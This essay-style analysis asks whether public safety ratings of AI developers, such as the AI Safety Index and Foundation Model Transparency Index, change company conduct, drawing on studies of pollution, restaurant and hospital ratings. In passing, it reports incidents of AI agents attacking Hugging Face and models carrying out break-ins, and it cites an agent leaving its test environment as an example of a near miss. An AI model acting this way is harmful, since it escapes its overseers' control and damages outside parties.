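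The same reasoning applies to keeping a promise, because a company that responds only to these incentives will drop a pledge once keeping it would hurt the company more than the criticism would. How much a pause hurts a company depends heavily on what its rivals do. Krishan (2026), in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, reported Tegmark as saying that people inside the companies feel trapped, since a company that stopped alone would lose its business to competitors. Sabina Nong, who led the evidence-gathering for the index, told Krishan that Anthropic would now consider certain pauses only if its competitors did the same. That condition greatly reduces both the harm the pledge could do to Anthropic's business and the chance that the pledge will ever take effect.

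If companies made the easiest disclosures first, that would not prove that public pressure caused the changes. A company that had never thought about the indicators before would also start with the easy ones, as would one preparing for new laws. The institute linked the fuller safety frameworks of 2026 to approaching American and European compliance deadlines. A stronger test would compare companies that face the same laws but differ in how much they depend on public goodwill. The inequality also leaves out managers who adopt a practice because they think it is right.

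### What readers of the press learn

Newspaper readers in general have little direct leverage over a developer. Press coverage matters mainly because managers know that customers, investors, employees and officials read it too.

The institute's website lists six outlets that covered the 2024 edition of the AI Safety Index and eleven for each of the two 2025 editions. The list for the December edition includes the *New York Times*, the *Financial Times* and Reuters. The lists are selective and don't show how many people read the stories, but they show that the index reaches well beyond specialists.

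Reporters need a result they can explain in a sentence, which is much easier with a letter grade than with SaferAI's 65 criteria. They can omit or garble details below the top places. AFP's story on the July 2026 index put DeepSeek fifth and Z.ai eighth, but the institute had ranked Z.ai fifth and DeepSeek eighth. NDTV carried the error, as did The Straits Times' *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think-tank warns*, although the same story placed xAI seventh and "just ahead of" DeepSeek. Z.ai had the highest score of the three Chinese companies, but these reports ranked it last among them. A company is unlikely to improve its reputation by outranking a competitor if the press reverses their order.

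A company can most easily answer bad coverage with a statement. After the December 2025 edition, OpenAI said it was working with independent experts on safeguards, and Google pointed to its safety framework, according to The Independent's *‘Most harmful’ AI revealed in new safety study*. In July 2025, Google DeepMind had told TIME that the latest ratings from SaferAI and the institute left out some of its safety efforts. The companies announced no change of practice in these replies. They may still have acted on the ratings, since a press office would probably say much the same while colleagues were fixing the problem.

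Press coverage also makes it hard to tell whether an audience is reacting to a rating or to what a company did. On 17 July 2025, the day the institute published its second index, Fortune (2025) ran a story about xAI releasing its Grok 4 model without a safety report, and cited the index as background. The missing report was enough to give readers a good reason to think worse of xAI, even without a grade. The index may even have softened the criticism, because Fortune used it to explain that all the major companies lacked robust safety strategies, which could make xAI's failure to publish a report look typical of the industry.

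### Consumers and the Pentagon dispute

A chatbot subscriber can cancel and switch to a rival's product the same day. One cancellation costs a developer almost nothing, so consumers have leverage only when many switch within a short time.

Customers need a simple rating of the product they are considering, and a company grade is an imperfect substitute. The index's overall grade combines the harm a company's chatbot does now with matters such as the company's plan for controlling superintelligence. The Independent nevertheless ran a headline promising to reveal the "most harmful" AI, as if the index rated products. A parent choosing a chatbot for a teenager would learn more from the Current Harms grade alone.

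Consumers seem more likely to act because of harm to users than because of a grade. Tegmark told Kulp that reports of teenage suicides allegedly encouraged by chatbots, inappropriate interactions with minors and major cyberattacks had made many people realise that the dangers were already here. A survey could separate the effect of such events from the effect of grades by asking a developer's former customers why they left, and only then whether they knew its grade. Asking people whether they would leave an unsafe company gives weaker evidence, because they can say yes without having to leave.

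In February 2026 Anthropic refused to allow the Pentagon unrestricted military use of its models and forfeited the contract, as Krishan recounts. It ruled out fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Anyone who took up Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, out of approval that month, or dropped it out of disapproval, was reacting to the company's conduct. The institute published no edition between December 2025 and July 2026, so Anthropic's grade stayed at C+ throughout the dispute. Download and subscription figures from those weeks could help measure how strongly users respond when a company takes a public stand and loses a contract over it, but not how they respond to a grade.

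The dispute also shows that customers can push against safety limits. The Pentagon wanted fewer restrictions and used its buying power to try to get them. In terms of the inequality, this raised the cost of keeping the red lines by at least the value of the contract, and Anthropic kept them anyway. The refusal alone doesn't show whether the company expected to gain more elsewhere or its leaders were willing to take the loss.

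### Business customers

A large business customer has more leverage than any individual user. It can put conditions in a contract, ask for test results before signing, or move an account worth millions to another supplier. It also employs people to read documents that consumers are unlikely to read.

Such a buyer needs the evidence behind a grade more than the grade itself. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026), written for technology buyers, recommended the index as a benchmark of how suppliers govern themselves, but warned that its scores do not certify how a model performs in use. It advised procurement teams to ask suppliers for current evaluation results, independent tests where these exist, incident-handling procedures, monitoring after deployment, and an explanation of any material change to their safety commitments. The last request could put pressure on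 the companies that weakened their pause pledges, because a supplier that wants the contract has to give some answer. But the article names no buyer that has made these requests or changed supplier because of a grade.

The effect on buyers is also likely to be modest because the three companies that lead the index, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, make some of the most capable models. A business that wants the strongest model will probably choose one of the three without looking at the ranking, and looking would only confirm its choice. Pressure from buyers should therefore fall mainly on lower-ranked companies, such as Meta or Mistral, that compete for the same contracts. Even these companies can appeal to buyers on other grounds. Mistral, for example, defended open models against the July index, and the same argument is a selling point with these buyers.

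A rating could put more direct pressure on AI developers if a large purchaser wrote it into its rules, for example by requiring a minimum grade in Risk Assessment. The chance that a company just below the minimum loses a contract because of its grade would then rise from a guess of a few percent to near certainty. The purchaser would have to trust the grade a great deal to do this, because a small change in reviewers' opinions can move a company from one letter grade to the next.

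### Investors

Investors can refuse to fund a developer, attach conditions to their money or sell their shares. Because they fund the training of models, they could influence even a decision as expensive as delaying one. But they also share in the profits from releasing early, and an investor who expects the fastest company to win the market may sell if the developer delays a model.

A safety rating helps people make investment decisions only if it helps them foresee losses, such as those from lawsuits, bans or the departure of important customers. The current ratings don't estimate such losses, and their ranking of companies can mislead investors. According to the AFP story in NDTV, Anthropic released its Mythos model in April 2026 only to a handful of trusted organisations because of what it could do in cyberattacks. On 12 June the US government blocked the company from releasing the model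 to foreigners, and it lifted the ban on 30 June. Anthropic had the highest grade in the index throughout. The index measures how well a company manages danger relative to a standard, so a company with better practices can still face more commercial risk if its models are more dangerous. To judge that risk, an investor would have to combine the grade with an estimate of what the models can do.

Economists normally measure investors' reactions with an event study, which compares a company's share price just after an announcement with the price expected from the market's movement. The method works only if the announcement surprises investors. Google DeepMind's total score fell by 0.07 in July 2026 and its letter grade stayed the same, so the index gave its parent company's shareholders little news. The parent company is also so large, and investors have so many other reasons to buy or sell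 its shares on a given day, that the effect of even a strong opinion about its AI safety practices could be hard to detect. xAI's fall from a D to an F would be a better test if no other news about the company came out at the same time.

### Employees and people considering a job

Employees have leverage because a developer can't easily replace researchers with rare skills. They can raise a problem with managers, refuse a task, sign a letter or leave. People considering a job can turn the company down, or ask it awkward questions and decide based on the answers.

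A rating helps job candidates and current staff in different ways. A candidate comparing two offers can learn a good deal from the index's evidence on governance and whistleblowing, particularly about what might happen to an employee who complained. Knowing that Meta enforces a non-disparagement agreement is more useful to that person than knowing that Meta has a D+. Current staff already know much of what the index contains, and often more. The grade gives them an outside judgement that their managers and colleagues have also seen. Managers can dismiss an employee as difficult for saying that the company's pledges are weak, but it is harder to dismiss the same criticism from seven experts when newspapers have reported it.

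The most direct evidence that ratings have this effect comes from a rater, Tegmark, who told Axios in July 2026 that the institute's survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions". He is in a good position to hear of such discussions, but he has an interest in the index's success, and he didn't name a company or a decision. An account from an employee who had used a grade to get a policy changed would be much stronger evidence.

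Employees sometimes act together, as in the July 2026 letter "Pacing the Frontier". Showing that a rating prompted such a letter would require signatories who cited the grades or said the index had persuaded them to sign. The letter's date isn't enough to show this. The institute published its index on 7 July, but later that month the public also learned of the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents and the break-ins by Anthropic's models, which gave employees at both companies a more immediate reason to worry.

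### What the raters say in interviews

Tegmark has said that the index is not meant to shame companies, and his other remarks suggest that he wants it to reward those whose practices match their words. According to the Future of Life Institute, he said when the first edition came out that the aim was to give the public a clear picture of where the companies stood. In July 2025 he told TIME that people should be able to see easily who was "walking the walk". In a video published by the institute, he also discusses a "race to the top" on safety. In such a race, companies improve because they want to beat their rivals, without anyone having to embarrass them.

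But a company that wants to avoid last place is trying to avoid embarrassment, whatever the rater intended. Raters can't control whether a newspaper focuses on the best grades or the worst. Kulp's headline named Meta, DeepSeek and xAI as the companies with some of the worst possible grades, and the story ran under a photograph of Mark Zuckerberg.

Chow reported in 2024 that Siméon Campos of SaferAI said he aimed to develop a clear standard for how companies handle risk. Campos said xAI had scored zero because it had published almost nothing on the subject. He hoped this was temporary and offered to update the grade if the company published something within six months. Improving the grade this way would take little effort, so the inequality suggests that a company should accept the offer. By July 2025 xAI had a score of 18%, although SaferAI had changed its method in the meantime.

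Campos criticized particular acts more harshly. In July 2025 he told TIME that Google's release of Gemini 2.5 without safety information was an "egregious failure". He also called it "very bad process" that Anthropic had removed commitments on insider threats from its safety policy days before releasing its Claude 4 models. Readers can understand and repeat either complaint without knowing SaferAI's percentages. For a rater who wants public pressure, a specific failure may be more useful than the score it helps to explain.

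Tegmark takes the companies' growing willingness to answer his survey as a sign of influence. He told Axios that there had been little or no interest at first and that more than half of the companies now took part, adding, "It shows that they care." Participation is higher than in the early days but has not grown since December 2025, when five of eight companies responded. Five of nine did in July 2026. According to Kulp, Meta was the only American company that had not responded to the December survey. In July Meta took part and xAI did not. Meta's score rose that month and xAI's fell sharply, perhaps partly because a company that answers gives the reviewers more evidence and earns credit for answering.

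Neither Campos nor Tegmark relies on publicity alone. Campos offered his ratings only as a stopgap. In an interview carried by Magzter, Tegmark said that a lack of regulation had put the companies in a "race to the bottom", with no incentive to prioritize safety. He told Krishan that the system could work in the end only with "binding safety standards on everyone". Such standards would make C in the inequality much smaller for a delay.

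### Whether first place flatters the leader

A ranking puts some company first even if every company does badly. Anthropic has come first in all four editions of the AI Safety Index, with a C in 2024 and a C+ in each edition since. If people remember the rank but forget the grade, Anthropic gets a reputation for safety that the index's reviewers did not intend.

The institute's defence is that its reviewers grade against "absolute performance standards", so a company doesn't get a higher grade just for being better than its competitors, and every company could fail.

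The headlines of July 2026 mostly support this defence. Axios led with companies retreating from their safety pledges, and so did Here & Now's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026), a short item on American public radio. *AI 기업, 개발 매몰돼 안전은 후퇴* (민, 2026), in the South Korean newspaper *Seoul Shinmun*, means roughly that AI companies are immersed in development while safety retreats. NDTV and The Straits Times wrote that the industry was lagging or falling short. None of these five headlines mentions Anthropic. Editors clearly found the low grades a better story than the winner, though this is a small sample and two of the headlines sit above the same AFP story.

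Krishan's headline was the exception. It called Anthropic the "safest" AI company, in quotation marks, and mentioned a reported link between its technology and a strike on a girls' school in Iran. (Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, had told Bloomberg that he didn't know how the system had been used.) The headline is ironic only if readers accept that first place means safest. The article's opening sentence calls Anthropic the safest without quotation marks and attributes that judgement to independent experts, who had given the company a C+ and criticised its military work.

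Earlier coverage used the companies' ranking more freely. *TIME* headlined its article on the first edition with the question of which companies were the safest and least safe. The institute has encouraged this itself. Its press release *Google DeepMind Falls Behind OpenAI in Latest Safety Review* (Hardin, 2025) reported a change in the ranking before the shortcomings of all the companies. Even Tegmark can call companies good when they are only better than the others. He told Krishan that he would find it interesting to know whether nationality, or wealth and experience, had made the top three "good at safety", although his own panel had given them a C+ and two Cs.

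Absolute grades stop a company from benefiting just because its competitors are worse, but only with audiences that can act on an absolute judgement. A journalist can report that every company did badly, and a legislator can decide that the whole industry needs rules. But a customer has to buy from one of the companies, so if the highest grade is a C+, a cautious customer will choose the company that got it, just as they would if it had an A. A researcher who has decided to work at one of these companies faces the same choice.

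The index has to reward the leader in some way if it is to create competition. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index 2024* (2024) lists "highlighting commendable efforts" among the ways it is meant to encourage responsible development. But a reward for rank gives the leader no reason to go further once it is comfortably ahead. In July 2026 Anthropic led OpenAI by 0.38 points and could have lost almost all of that without losing first place. It had weakened its pause pledge since the December edition, and its total score fell by 0.01. The reviewers may have judged that improvements elsewhere offset the damage, but neither Anthropic's rank nor its letter grade showed the public that it had withdrawn a major promise. Readers learned of it from the institute's written findings, which most of the July headlines drew on.

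The choice of scale also matters. In American schools a C+ is an unimpressive pass, so the letter can suggest that Anthropic has met some minimum requirement, although the institute has never defined one. SaferAI adds a verbal label to its numbers. In July 2025 it placed Anthropic first with 35%, and TIME reported that no company had done better than "weak". A company would find that rating much harder to advertise than a C+.

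## What ratings did to firms in other industries

Researchers know more about the effects of ratings in other industries, because someone other than the rater often measures the conduct being rated. US factories have to report their toxic emissions to the government, inspectors visit restaurant kitchens, and hospitals count deaths. Researchers can therefore check whether firms behaved differently after a grade, not only whether their next grade was higher. The results are mixed. *Shamed and Able* (Chatterji and Toffel, 2007) cites a broad review of laws that require organisations to disclose information. The review found that few of these laws had changed behaviour as intended.

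### Pollution after a poor grade

Chatterji and Toffel's own 2010 study is some of the best evidence that a rating can work. They studied what happened when KLD Research & Analytics, an American agency that rates companies' social and environmental conduct for investors, expanded its coverage. KLD had covered the largest US companies since 1991. In 2001 it added every company in the Russell 1000, a stock index of large firms, and in 2003 every company in the Russell 2000, an index of smaller ones. The companies had no say in being added, and KLD did not pick them for their pollution.

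This made it possible to compare newly rated companies with others that KLD still left out. Chatterji and Toffel followed 653 listed companies from 1999 to 2004 and used a method called difference-in-differences:

**effect = (rated after − rated before) − (unrated after − unrated before)**

The second bracket removes whatever happened to both groups, such as a new law or a cheaper technology.

KLD could list up to seven environmental strengths and seven concerns for each company. Companies whose first rating contained only concerns cut their toxic emissions by 0.64 log points more than unrated companies did, leaving their emissions about 47% lower than if they had followed the unrated companies' trend. Their rate of penalties for breaking environmental law was about 43% lower on the same comparison. Companies with a mixed or good first rating improved less.

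The improvement came from companies that emitted more per dollar of revenue than the median for their industry. Among cleaner companies, a poor rating had no detectable effect. Chatterji and Toffel attribute this to cost, because a dirty company can still make easy cuts while a clean one may need new equipment. *Can Ratings Have Indirect Effects?* (Sharkey and Bromley, 2015) gives examples of reductions that took little effort. One electronics firm lowered its lead emissions by replacing a solder bath every 24 months instead of every 18. At a chemicals firm, supervisors walked round every four hours to look for leaks.

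The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. Chatterji and Toffel took the logarithm of emissions plus one pound, so a company that went from 20,000 pounds to none would count as a fall of almost ten on that scale. A few such companies could account for much of the average. They had only the change from 1999 to 2000 to check whether the groups had been moving in parallel before the ratings. Their data ended in 2004, so they couldn't tell whether the reductions lasted. They also acknowledged that companies might have responded to other pressures connected with the ratings.

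Sharkey and Bromley used the same expansion to study whether a company reacts when KLD rates its competitors. They followed 252 companies from 2000 to 2004 and identified each one's competitors by comparing the product descriptions in their annual reports. On average, a company's emissions were 6.6% lower for each one-percentage-point increase in the share of its competitors that KLD rated.

Companies with a poor rating reduced their emissions as KLD rated more of their peers, but only in industries with heavy regulation or strong competition. Unrated companies did so only in heavily regulated industries, such as chemicals, paper and metals. They may have expected KLD to rate them next, or they may have copied rivals that were already reducing their emissions. Sharkey and Bromley concluded that ratings complement regulation and competition but can't reliably replace them.

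Sharkey and Bromley's estimates also need some caution. If each percentage point lowered emissions by 6.6%, ten points would cut them by almost half, which is hard to believe as an effect of other companies' ratings. They also found that companies with good, mixed or neutral ratings cut emissions at least as much as poorly rated ones, whereas Chatterji and Toffel found that the improvement was concentrated among the poorly rated. The difference may come from how each pair accounted for changes over time. Sharkey and Bromley allowed for a steady trend but not for shocks in particular years, because they could not separate such shocks from KLD's expansions in 2001 and 2003. Anything else that lowered emissions in those years may have inflated their estimates.

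### Restaurant grades and a disputed fall in illness

In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens. Two months later, Los Angeles County began giving each restaurant a hygiene card after its next inspection: an A for a score of 90 or more out of 100, a B for 80 to 89, a C for 70 to 79, and just the numerical score for anything lower. Some cities in the county required restaurants to display the card in the window immediately, while others let owners decide for a time.

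Jin and Leslie found in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003) that restaurants' hygiene scores rose by 4.4 points where displaying grade cards was compulsory and by 3.3 where it was voluntary. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue didn't change with its hygiene score. With compulsory cards, revenue rose by 5.7% for restaurants with an A (nearly $15,000 a year for an average one), rose by about 0.7% for those with a B, and fell by about 1% for those with a C. Jin and Leslie also estimated that compulsory cards reduced hospital admissions for food-borne illness by 20%.

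Nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world have since adopted restaurant grading, and the illness finding came up in 61% of the policy debates that Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader identified in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019). They reproduced the finding, but when they extended the hospital data to cover 1983 to 2009, they found a different explanation for it.

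Southern California had suffered one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history, mostly from contaminated eggs. Cases peaked around 1994 and were still falling when Los Angeles introduced its restaurant grade cards. In 1998 the salmonella rate fell by about 20% in Los Angeles County, but by 41% in neighbouring Orange County, which did not grade restaurants. Ho and colleagues also ran a placebo test, applying Jin and Leslie's model to the other counties of Southern California, none of which had changed its grading policy. The model showed the same apparent effect of grading there.

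The model also contained a statistical flaw. Jin and Leslie had used admissions for other digestive disorders as a second comparison, since restaurant hygiene should not affect them. This calls for subtracting one difference-in-differences from another:

**effect of grading = effect on food-borne admissions − effect on other digestive admissions**

But their model assumed that both kinds of admission followed the same trend outside Los Angeles. Ho and colleagues showed that the trends went in opposite directions. The table gives the changes in log admissions after January 1998 when the model allows each kind its own trend.

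| Type of admission | Los Angeles | Rest of Southern California | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food-borne | −0.19 | −0.19 | 0.00 |
| Other digestive | +0.08 | +0.09 | −0.01 |

With separate trends for food-borne and other admissions, the effect of grading is 0.02, or practically nothing. With a single trend, the model averages Southern California's fall in food-borne admissions and its rise in other admissions into −0.05, and compares both Los Angeles figures with that average. This makes the fall in food-borne admissions in Los Angeles look much too large for the region, and the rise in other admissions look too large as well. Subtracting one from the other gives a spurious effect of −0.28.

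Jin and Leslie (2019) stood by their conclusion in a reply. They reported that the decline in Los Angeles was pronounced compared with central and northern California but not statistically significant compared with the rest of Southern California. The southern comparison matters more because the outbreak was in the south, and it gives no good reason to think that the cards kept people out of hospital, though it doesn't prove that they didn't. In a working-paper version of their study, Ho and colleagues wrote that designs that avoid false positives can't detect even a substantial effect, because a few outbreaks account for most admissions.

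Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on hygiene scores and revenue. Another study, *Digitizing Disclosure*, supports the idea that diners respond to grades. It was a collaboration with the City of San Francisco and the review site Yelp, and tested what happens when hygiene scores appear on restaurants' Yelp pages. Purchase intentions for restaurants with low scores fell by 12% relative to the others, and by a further 9% when Yelp added an alert to the worst ones. Restaurants that had received an alert were also less likely to get a second.

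### Higher scores without better conduct

Reactivity is a change in behaviour caused by being measured, whether or not the thing measured improves. The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder studied it in American law schools, which *U.S. News & World Report* ranks, by interviewing administrators, employers and alumni. As Sharkey and Bromley recount, the schools denounced the rankings at first. But applicants and employers found the rankings convenient for comparing schools, and the schools needed both groups, so they began to put effort into activities that would raise their rank, even where the benefit to students was less clear. If a ranking counts entrants' test scores, for example, a school can rise by moving money from teaching to scholarships for applicants who test well.

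The rankings could also be self-fulfilling. According to Chatterji and Toffel's summary, poorly ranked law schools then attracted weaker applicants and had more trouble raising money, so they declined. The polluting companies instead improved after a poor rating. One likely reason is that a poor rank makes it harder for a school to get the good applicants and donations it needs to improve, while a factory needs neither to repair a leaking valve. A poorly rated AI developer may be more like the law school if researchers who care about safety avoid it, since it would need those researchers in order to improve.

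Report cards on heart surgery had a different problem, because providers can improve their results by choosing their patients. Ho and colleagues cite a 2003 study in which David Dranove and co-authors concluded that the cards had reduced overall welfare because of this selection. As an invented example, suppose a surgeon operates on 90 patients with a 1% risk of death and 10 with a 20% risk. The expected number of deaths is 0.9 + 2.0 = 2.9, a rate of 2.9%. If the surgeon turns away the ten sickest patients, the expected rate falls to 1% although the surgery is no better, and people who may have needed the operation most go without it.

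Report cards can adjust for how ill the patients were, but a surgeon who examines a patient may see risks that the adjustment misses. Chatterji and Toffel cite other studies in which surgical outcomes improved after public reporting. Outcomes can improve even if surgeons turn away risky patients, because patients who never have the operation don't appear in a surgeon's results.

AI developers could also be selective, by skipping the tests most likely to produce embarrassing results. The AI Safety Index counteracts this by giving credit for trying hard to draw out a model's dangerous abilities. A rating that only counted the dangers companies reported would favor companies that didn't test for them.

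Inspectors may change their behaviour too. After Los Angeles introduced its grade cards, Jin and Leslie found a spike in hygiene scores at 90, the lowest score for an A. They thought it more likely that inspectors had overlooked a small violation to avoid denying a restaurant an A than that restaurants had aimed for 90 and stopped there. The Transparency Policy Project, which studies disclosure policies, mentions some evidence that inspectors have become more lenient over time. Daniel Ho's *Fudging the nudge* (2012) documented grade inflation in San Diego and erratic scoring in New York.

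An AI rater that depends on companies to answer its questionnaire has some reason to be similarly lenient. The AI Safety Index's low grades show no sign of this so far.

Companies report their own emissions, so some could also have reported reductions they never made. Sharkey and Bromley tested for this by checking whether reported reductions were smaller in states where inspectors visit more often, which makes a false report riskier. They found no such difference. But they had inspection data only from 2009, five years after their study period, and they classified each company by the state of its headquarters, which may not be where its factories are. Their test therefore makes widespread cheating less likely but doesn't rule it out.

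### Generous companies that gave less

A good grade can also make a company behave worse. In the early 1990s KLD rated companies as generous if they gave at least 1.5% of their pre-tax profits to charity. Its founders hoped that other companies would give more to earn the label. Ben Lewis and Chad Carlos, of Brigham Young University, describe the result in *Do Favorable ESG Ratings Lead to More Socially Responsible Behavior?*, on Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog. Companies with the label cut their giving by about a quarter, from an average of more than 2% of profits to about 1.5%. Companies without it did not change their giving in response.

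Lewis and Carlos suspect that the generous companies gave less after the rating because a good grade worried their managers, not because they relaxed once they had it. Most managers and investors of the time believed that a company should serve its shareholders first, so a reputation for generosity could suggest that it was wasting their money. Financial analysts and institutional investors did penalise well-rated companies, though only later. Managers may also have feared the scrutiny that comes with a good name. Lewis and Carlos rule out a return to normal after a few unusually generous years, because the companies had given more than the others for many years before the rating.

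The drop to about 1.5% fits either explanation. Managers who learned that 1.5% was enough for the label might have stopped paying for more, while managers who wanted to lose the label would have gone just below 1.5%. The average alone doesn't show which happened. If many companies ended up just above 1.5%, they were probably doing only enough to keep the label, and if many ended up just below, they were probably avoiding it.

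Some companies keep up their good conduct but stop talking about it. ARCS, an alliance of researchers on corporate sustainability, described other work by Carlos and Lewis in which one company promoted its place in an index for several years and then did not mention it for two. An AI developer might do the same if its investors or largest customers came to associate a high safety grade with slow releases or restrictive terms. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows that some customers object to a company's limits. But in comments published by BYU Marriott, his business school, Carlos suggested that a rating that backfires at first may still start a debate that changes attitudes over decades.

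### Which of the conditions AI developers meet

In these studies, ratings changed conduct most clearly when improvements were cheap, an audience could take its money elsewhere, regulators could intervene, and an independent party could measure the outcome. None of the studies tested all four conditions together, and the evidence for each comes from only one or two industries. The conditions are still useful for judging how ratings are likely to affect AI developers.

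The lowest-ranked developers still have many cheap improvements to make, as the dirtiest factories did. Mistral, for instance, could publish the safety framework it promised in 2024. But publishing a framework only describes what a developer intends to do, whereas stopping a leak reduces a factory's pollution the same day.

The pollution study also suggests that a poor grade has little effect on firms that have already made the easy changes. This matters less for pollution, because the firms that responded were the ones that polluted most for their size. If the pattern carries over to AI, ratings will have the least influence on the three highest-ranked developers. These developers make some of the most capable models, and a safety failure there could do the most damage.

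A diner who sees a C hygiene grade in a restaurant's window can go to another restaurant. AI customers can also change supplier, but they see the AI Safety Index in a news story or on a separate website, not when they are choosing a model. The Yelp experiment suggests that where a rating appears matters. The nearest AI equivalent of the window grade would be a grade shown in the app store or cloud catalogue where customers select a model.

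KLD's ratings, by contrast, guided more than $10 billion of investment, and some funds used them to determine what they could hold. When KLD downgraded Coca-Cola in 2006 over its labour and environmental practices in developing countries, TIAA-CREF, a large American pension manager, sold more than $50 million of the company's shares. An AI rating could have similar force if a large buyer required a minimum grade. But as with the law schools, an audience with leverage makes companies pursue whatever the rating measures, even if those are the wrong things.

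American, European and Chinese developers all face some binding rules, though these differ greatly. Sharkey and Bromley's results suggest that ratings would have more effect as these rules tighten, and might even influence unrated developers. But tighter rules make it harder to tell what the ratings achieved. Chatterji and Toffel could separate the effect of a rating from that of a new law because the unrated companies in their study faced the same legal changes as the rated ones.

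Comparing rated with unrated firms is hardly possible for AI. The July 2026 AI Safety Index graded nine companies, and other raters cover most of the remaining large developers, so there is no comparable unrated group. Researchers could study a developer when a rater first adds it, as the index added Mistral in July 2026, but one case would be weak evidence. Raters also tend to add developers that have become prominent, and prominence also brings other kinds of scrutiny. KLD avoided this problem by rating all the companies in whole stock indexes.

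The ratings themselves may still be more effective because there are so few leading AI developers. In Sharkey and Bromley's study, companies responded more when KLD rated more of their peers, and nearly all of a leading AI developer's peers are rated. But KLD rated only about a quarter of a company's peers on average, so applying the result to AI developers means extrapolating well beyond most of the data.

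In highly competitive industries, poorly rated polluters cut emissions sharply as KLD rated more of their competitors. But where KLD rated only an average share of the companies in such an industry, poorly rated companies emitted more than unrated ones. Sharkey and Bromley suggest that these companies may have decided to put success in the market ahead of the environment.

AI developers could respond either way, depending on how much a better grade would cost them. Competition should help ratings spread inexpensive disclosures but weaken their influence on the timing of releases, because a company that delays can lose customers to its rivals. The factories in the pollution studies seldom had to choose between a better rating and sales, since many of their reductions saved money or cost little.

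Much less of what AI developers do is measured independently. KLD could use emissions figures that companies had to report by law, with fines for false reports, and the Los Angeles inspectors went into the kitchens. AI raters have to rely mostly on what companies choose to disclose. Chatterji and Toffel proposed that government use its powers to collect the data and that other groups present it to the public. AI raters already present data to the public, but nobody collects it for them on a comparable scale.

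**Rare and extreme harms.** Even with full access to the companies, AI catastrophes would be too rare for researchers to measure whether ratings reduced them. Los Angeles County had several hundred hospital admissions a year for food-borne illness, and even these were too few to show reliably whether restaurant grading had reduced them. AI catastrophes would be far rarer. If, for illustration, each of nine developers had a 1% chance of causing one each year, the expected number would be 0.09 a year, or about one every 11 years. If ratings halved the risk, it would be about one every 22 years, and nobody could detect the difference within a decade.

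Ho and colleagues dealt with the small number of hospital admissions partly by counting milder cases. In Los Angeles, laboratories confirmed an average of 1,701 salmonella infections a year between 1995 and 1999, eight times the 213 that led to a hospital stay. Researchers could count these infections because California law requires doctors and laboratories to report them. For AI, the milder cases would be near misses, such as an agent leaving its test environment without doing harm. If AI developers could choose whether to report near misses, companies that reported them fully would appear more dangerous than those that didn't.

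## What AI developers changed after being rated

When a rater asks a company for information, the company's staff see what they have not published, and they may publish some of it before the score comes out. This can happen without any press coverage. The best evidence on this effect comes from the Foundation Model Transparency Index (FMTI), which has scored developers' disclosures three times.

### New disclosures in 2024

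In October 2023 the FMTI's team searched for public information on ten developers, which scored an average of 37 points out of 100. Six months later, *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman et al., 2024) used the same 100 indicators, but this time the team asked 19 developers to report on each one themselves, and 14 did. The team scored each report, discussed the scores with the company by email and in meetings, and published a final version that the company had checked.

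The average score rose 21 points to 58. Developers released previously unpublished information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. If all of it earned points, the average without it would have been about 41, so new disclosures could account for most of the rise.

All eight developers scored in both editions improved, gaining 19 points on average. AI21 Labs gained 50 points, and the other seven gained about 15 each. The index scored AI21 Labs for the same model both times, so the company earned those points by saying more about a model it had already released. The index also scored OpenAI for the same model, GPT-4, both times, and OpenAI gained one point.

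The index's founders had expected companies to fill gaps they had overlooked and to keep withholding what they had commercial or legal reasons to hide. The 2024 results mostly matched that expectation. Much of the new information concerned usage policies and the human labour behind training data, while companies stayed silent about the copyright status of their data and gave outsiders little access to it. But direct questions can also bring out some sensitive facts. Several companies revealed for the first time how much computation they had used to train their models, which rivals might find useful.

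Few of these disclosures required a company to change how it built or sold a model. Several companies clarified that they used no human labour to create training data, which was useful to know but changed nothing for any worker. Wan and colleagues did find that companies made one organisational change by setting up internal processes for preparing their reports. These processes could make the next round of disclosures easier if the companies take part again.

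### How much of the 2025 fall is real

Many developers did not take part again. For the index's 2025 edition, the team contacted 23 companies and scored 13, but only seven filed reports, all of which had also filed in 2024: AI21 Labs, Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta, OpenAI and Writer. Anthropic and Mistral filed in 2024 but not in 2025. A company that expects a low score may see little reason to spend staff time documenting its practices.

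The average fell to 40.69, almost back to its 2023 level. But the team had also changed the test, so a company could publish as much as before and still lose points. The team reorganised the indicators from 23 groups into 18 and added new ones on how companies acquire data, what they know about use of their models, and how they monitor them after release. Twelve indicators now cover data acquisition alone. For each method of acquiring data, such as licensing it or generating it with a model, one indicator covers whether the company discloses the five largest sources.

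The companies were different too. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI joined the index in 2025, and Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), a summary by members of the team, places all four in the bottom half. The published averages show roughly how much they matter:

- Thirteen companies averaging 40.69 have about 529 points in total.
- xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30, and Meta scored 31, which leaves about 59 for the other two.
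- The four newcomers therefore had about 87 points, or 22 each.
- The nine returning companies had the other 442, or about 49 each.

Excluding the newcomers removes about half of the 17-point fall. The two editions still aren't fully comparable, because five developers from the 2024 edition, including Microsoft and Stability AI, were not scored in 2025.

At least seven of the nine returning companies scored lower than before. Harder indicators could easily explain the small drops at Amazon (2 points), Anthropic (5) and Google (6). OpenAI lost 14 points, Meta 29 and Mistral 37. Mistral's fall may partly reflect its decision not to file a report, but Meta and OpenAI filed in both years. IBM rose to 95, at least 10 points above its 2024 score, so a high score was still possible under the new indicators.

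Some of the decline doesn't depend on the scoring. AI21 Labs, which had been the index's most improved participant, disclosed its training computation, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but none of them in 2025. Meta published no technical report for Llama 4, its flagship model. Google released the model card and technical report for Gemini 2.5 so late that British lawmakers questioned whether it had kept its public commitments. All three companies had been through the index at least twice, so taking part evidently doesn't ensure that a company keeps disclosing.

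### Do large developers aim for the middle?

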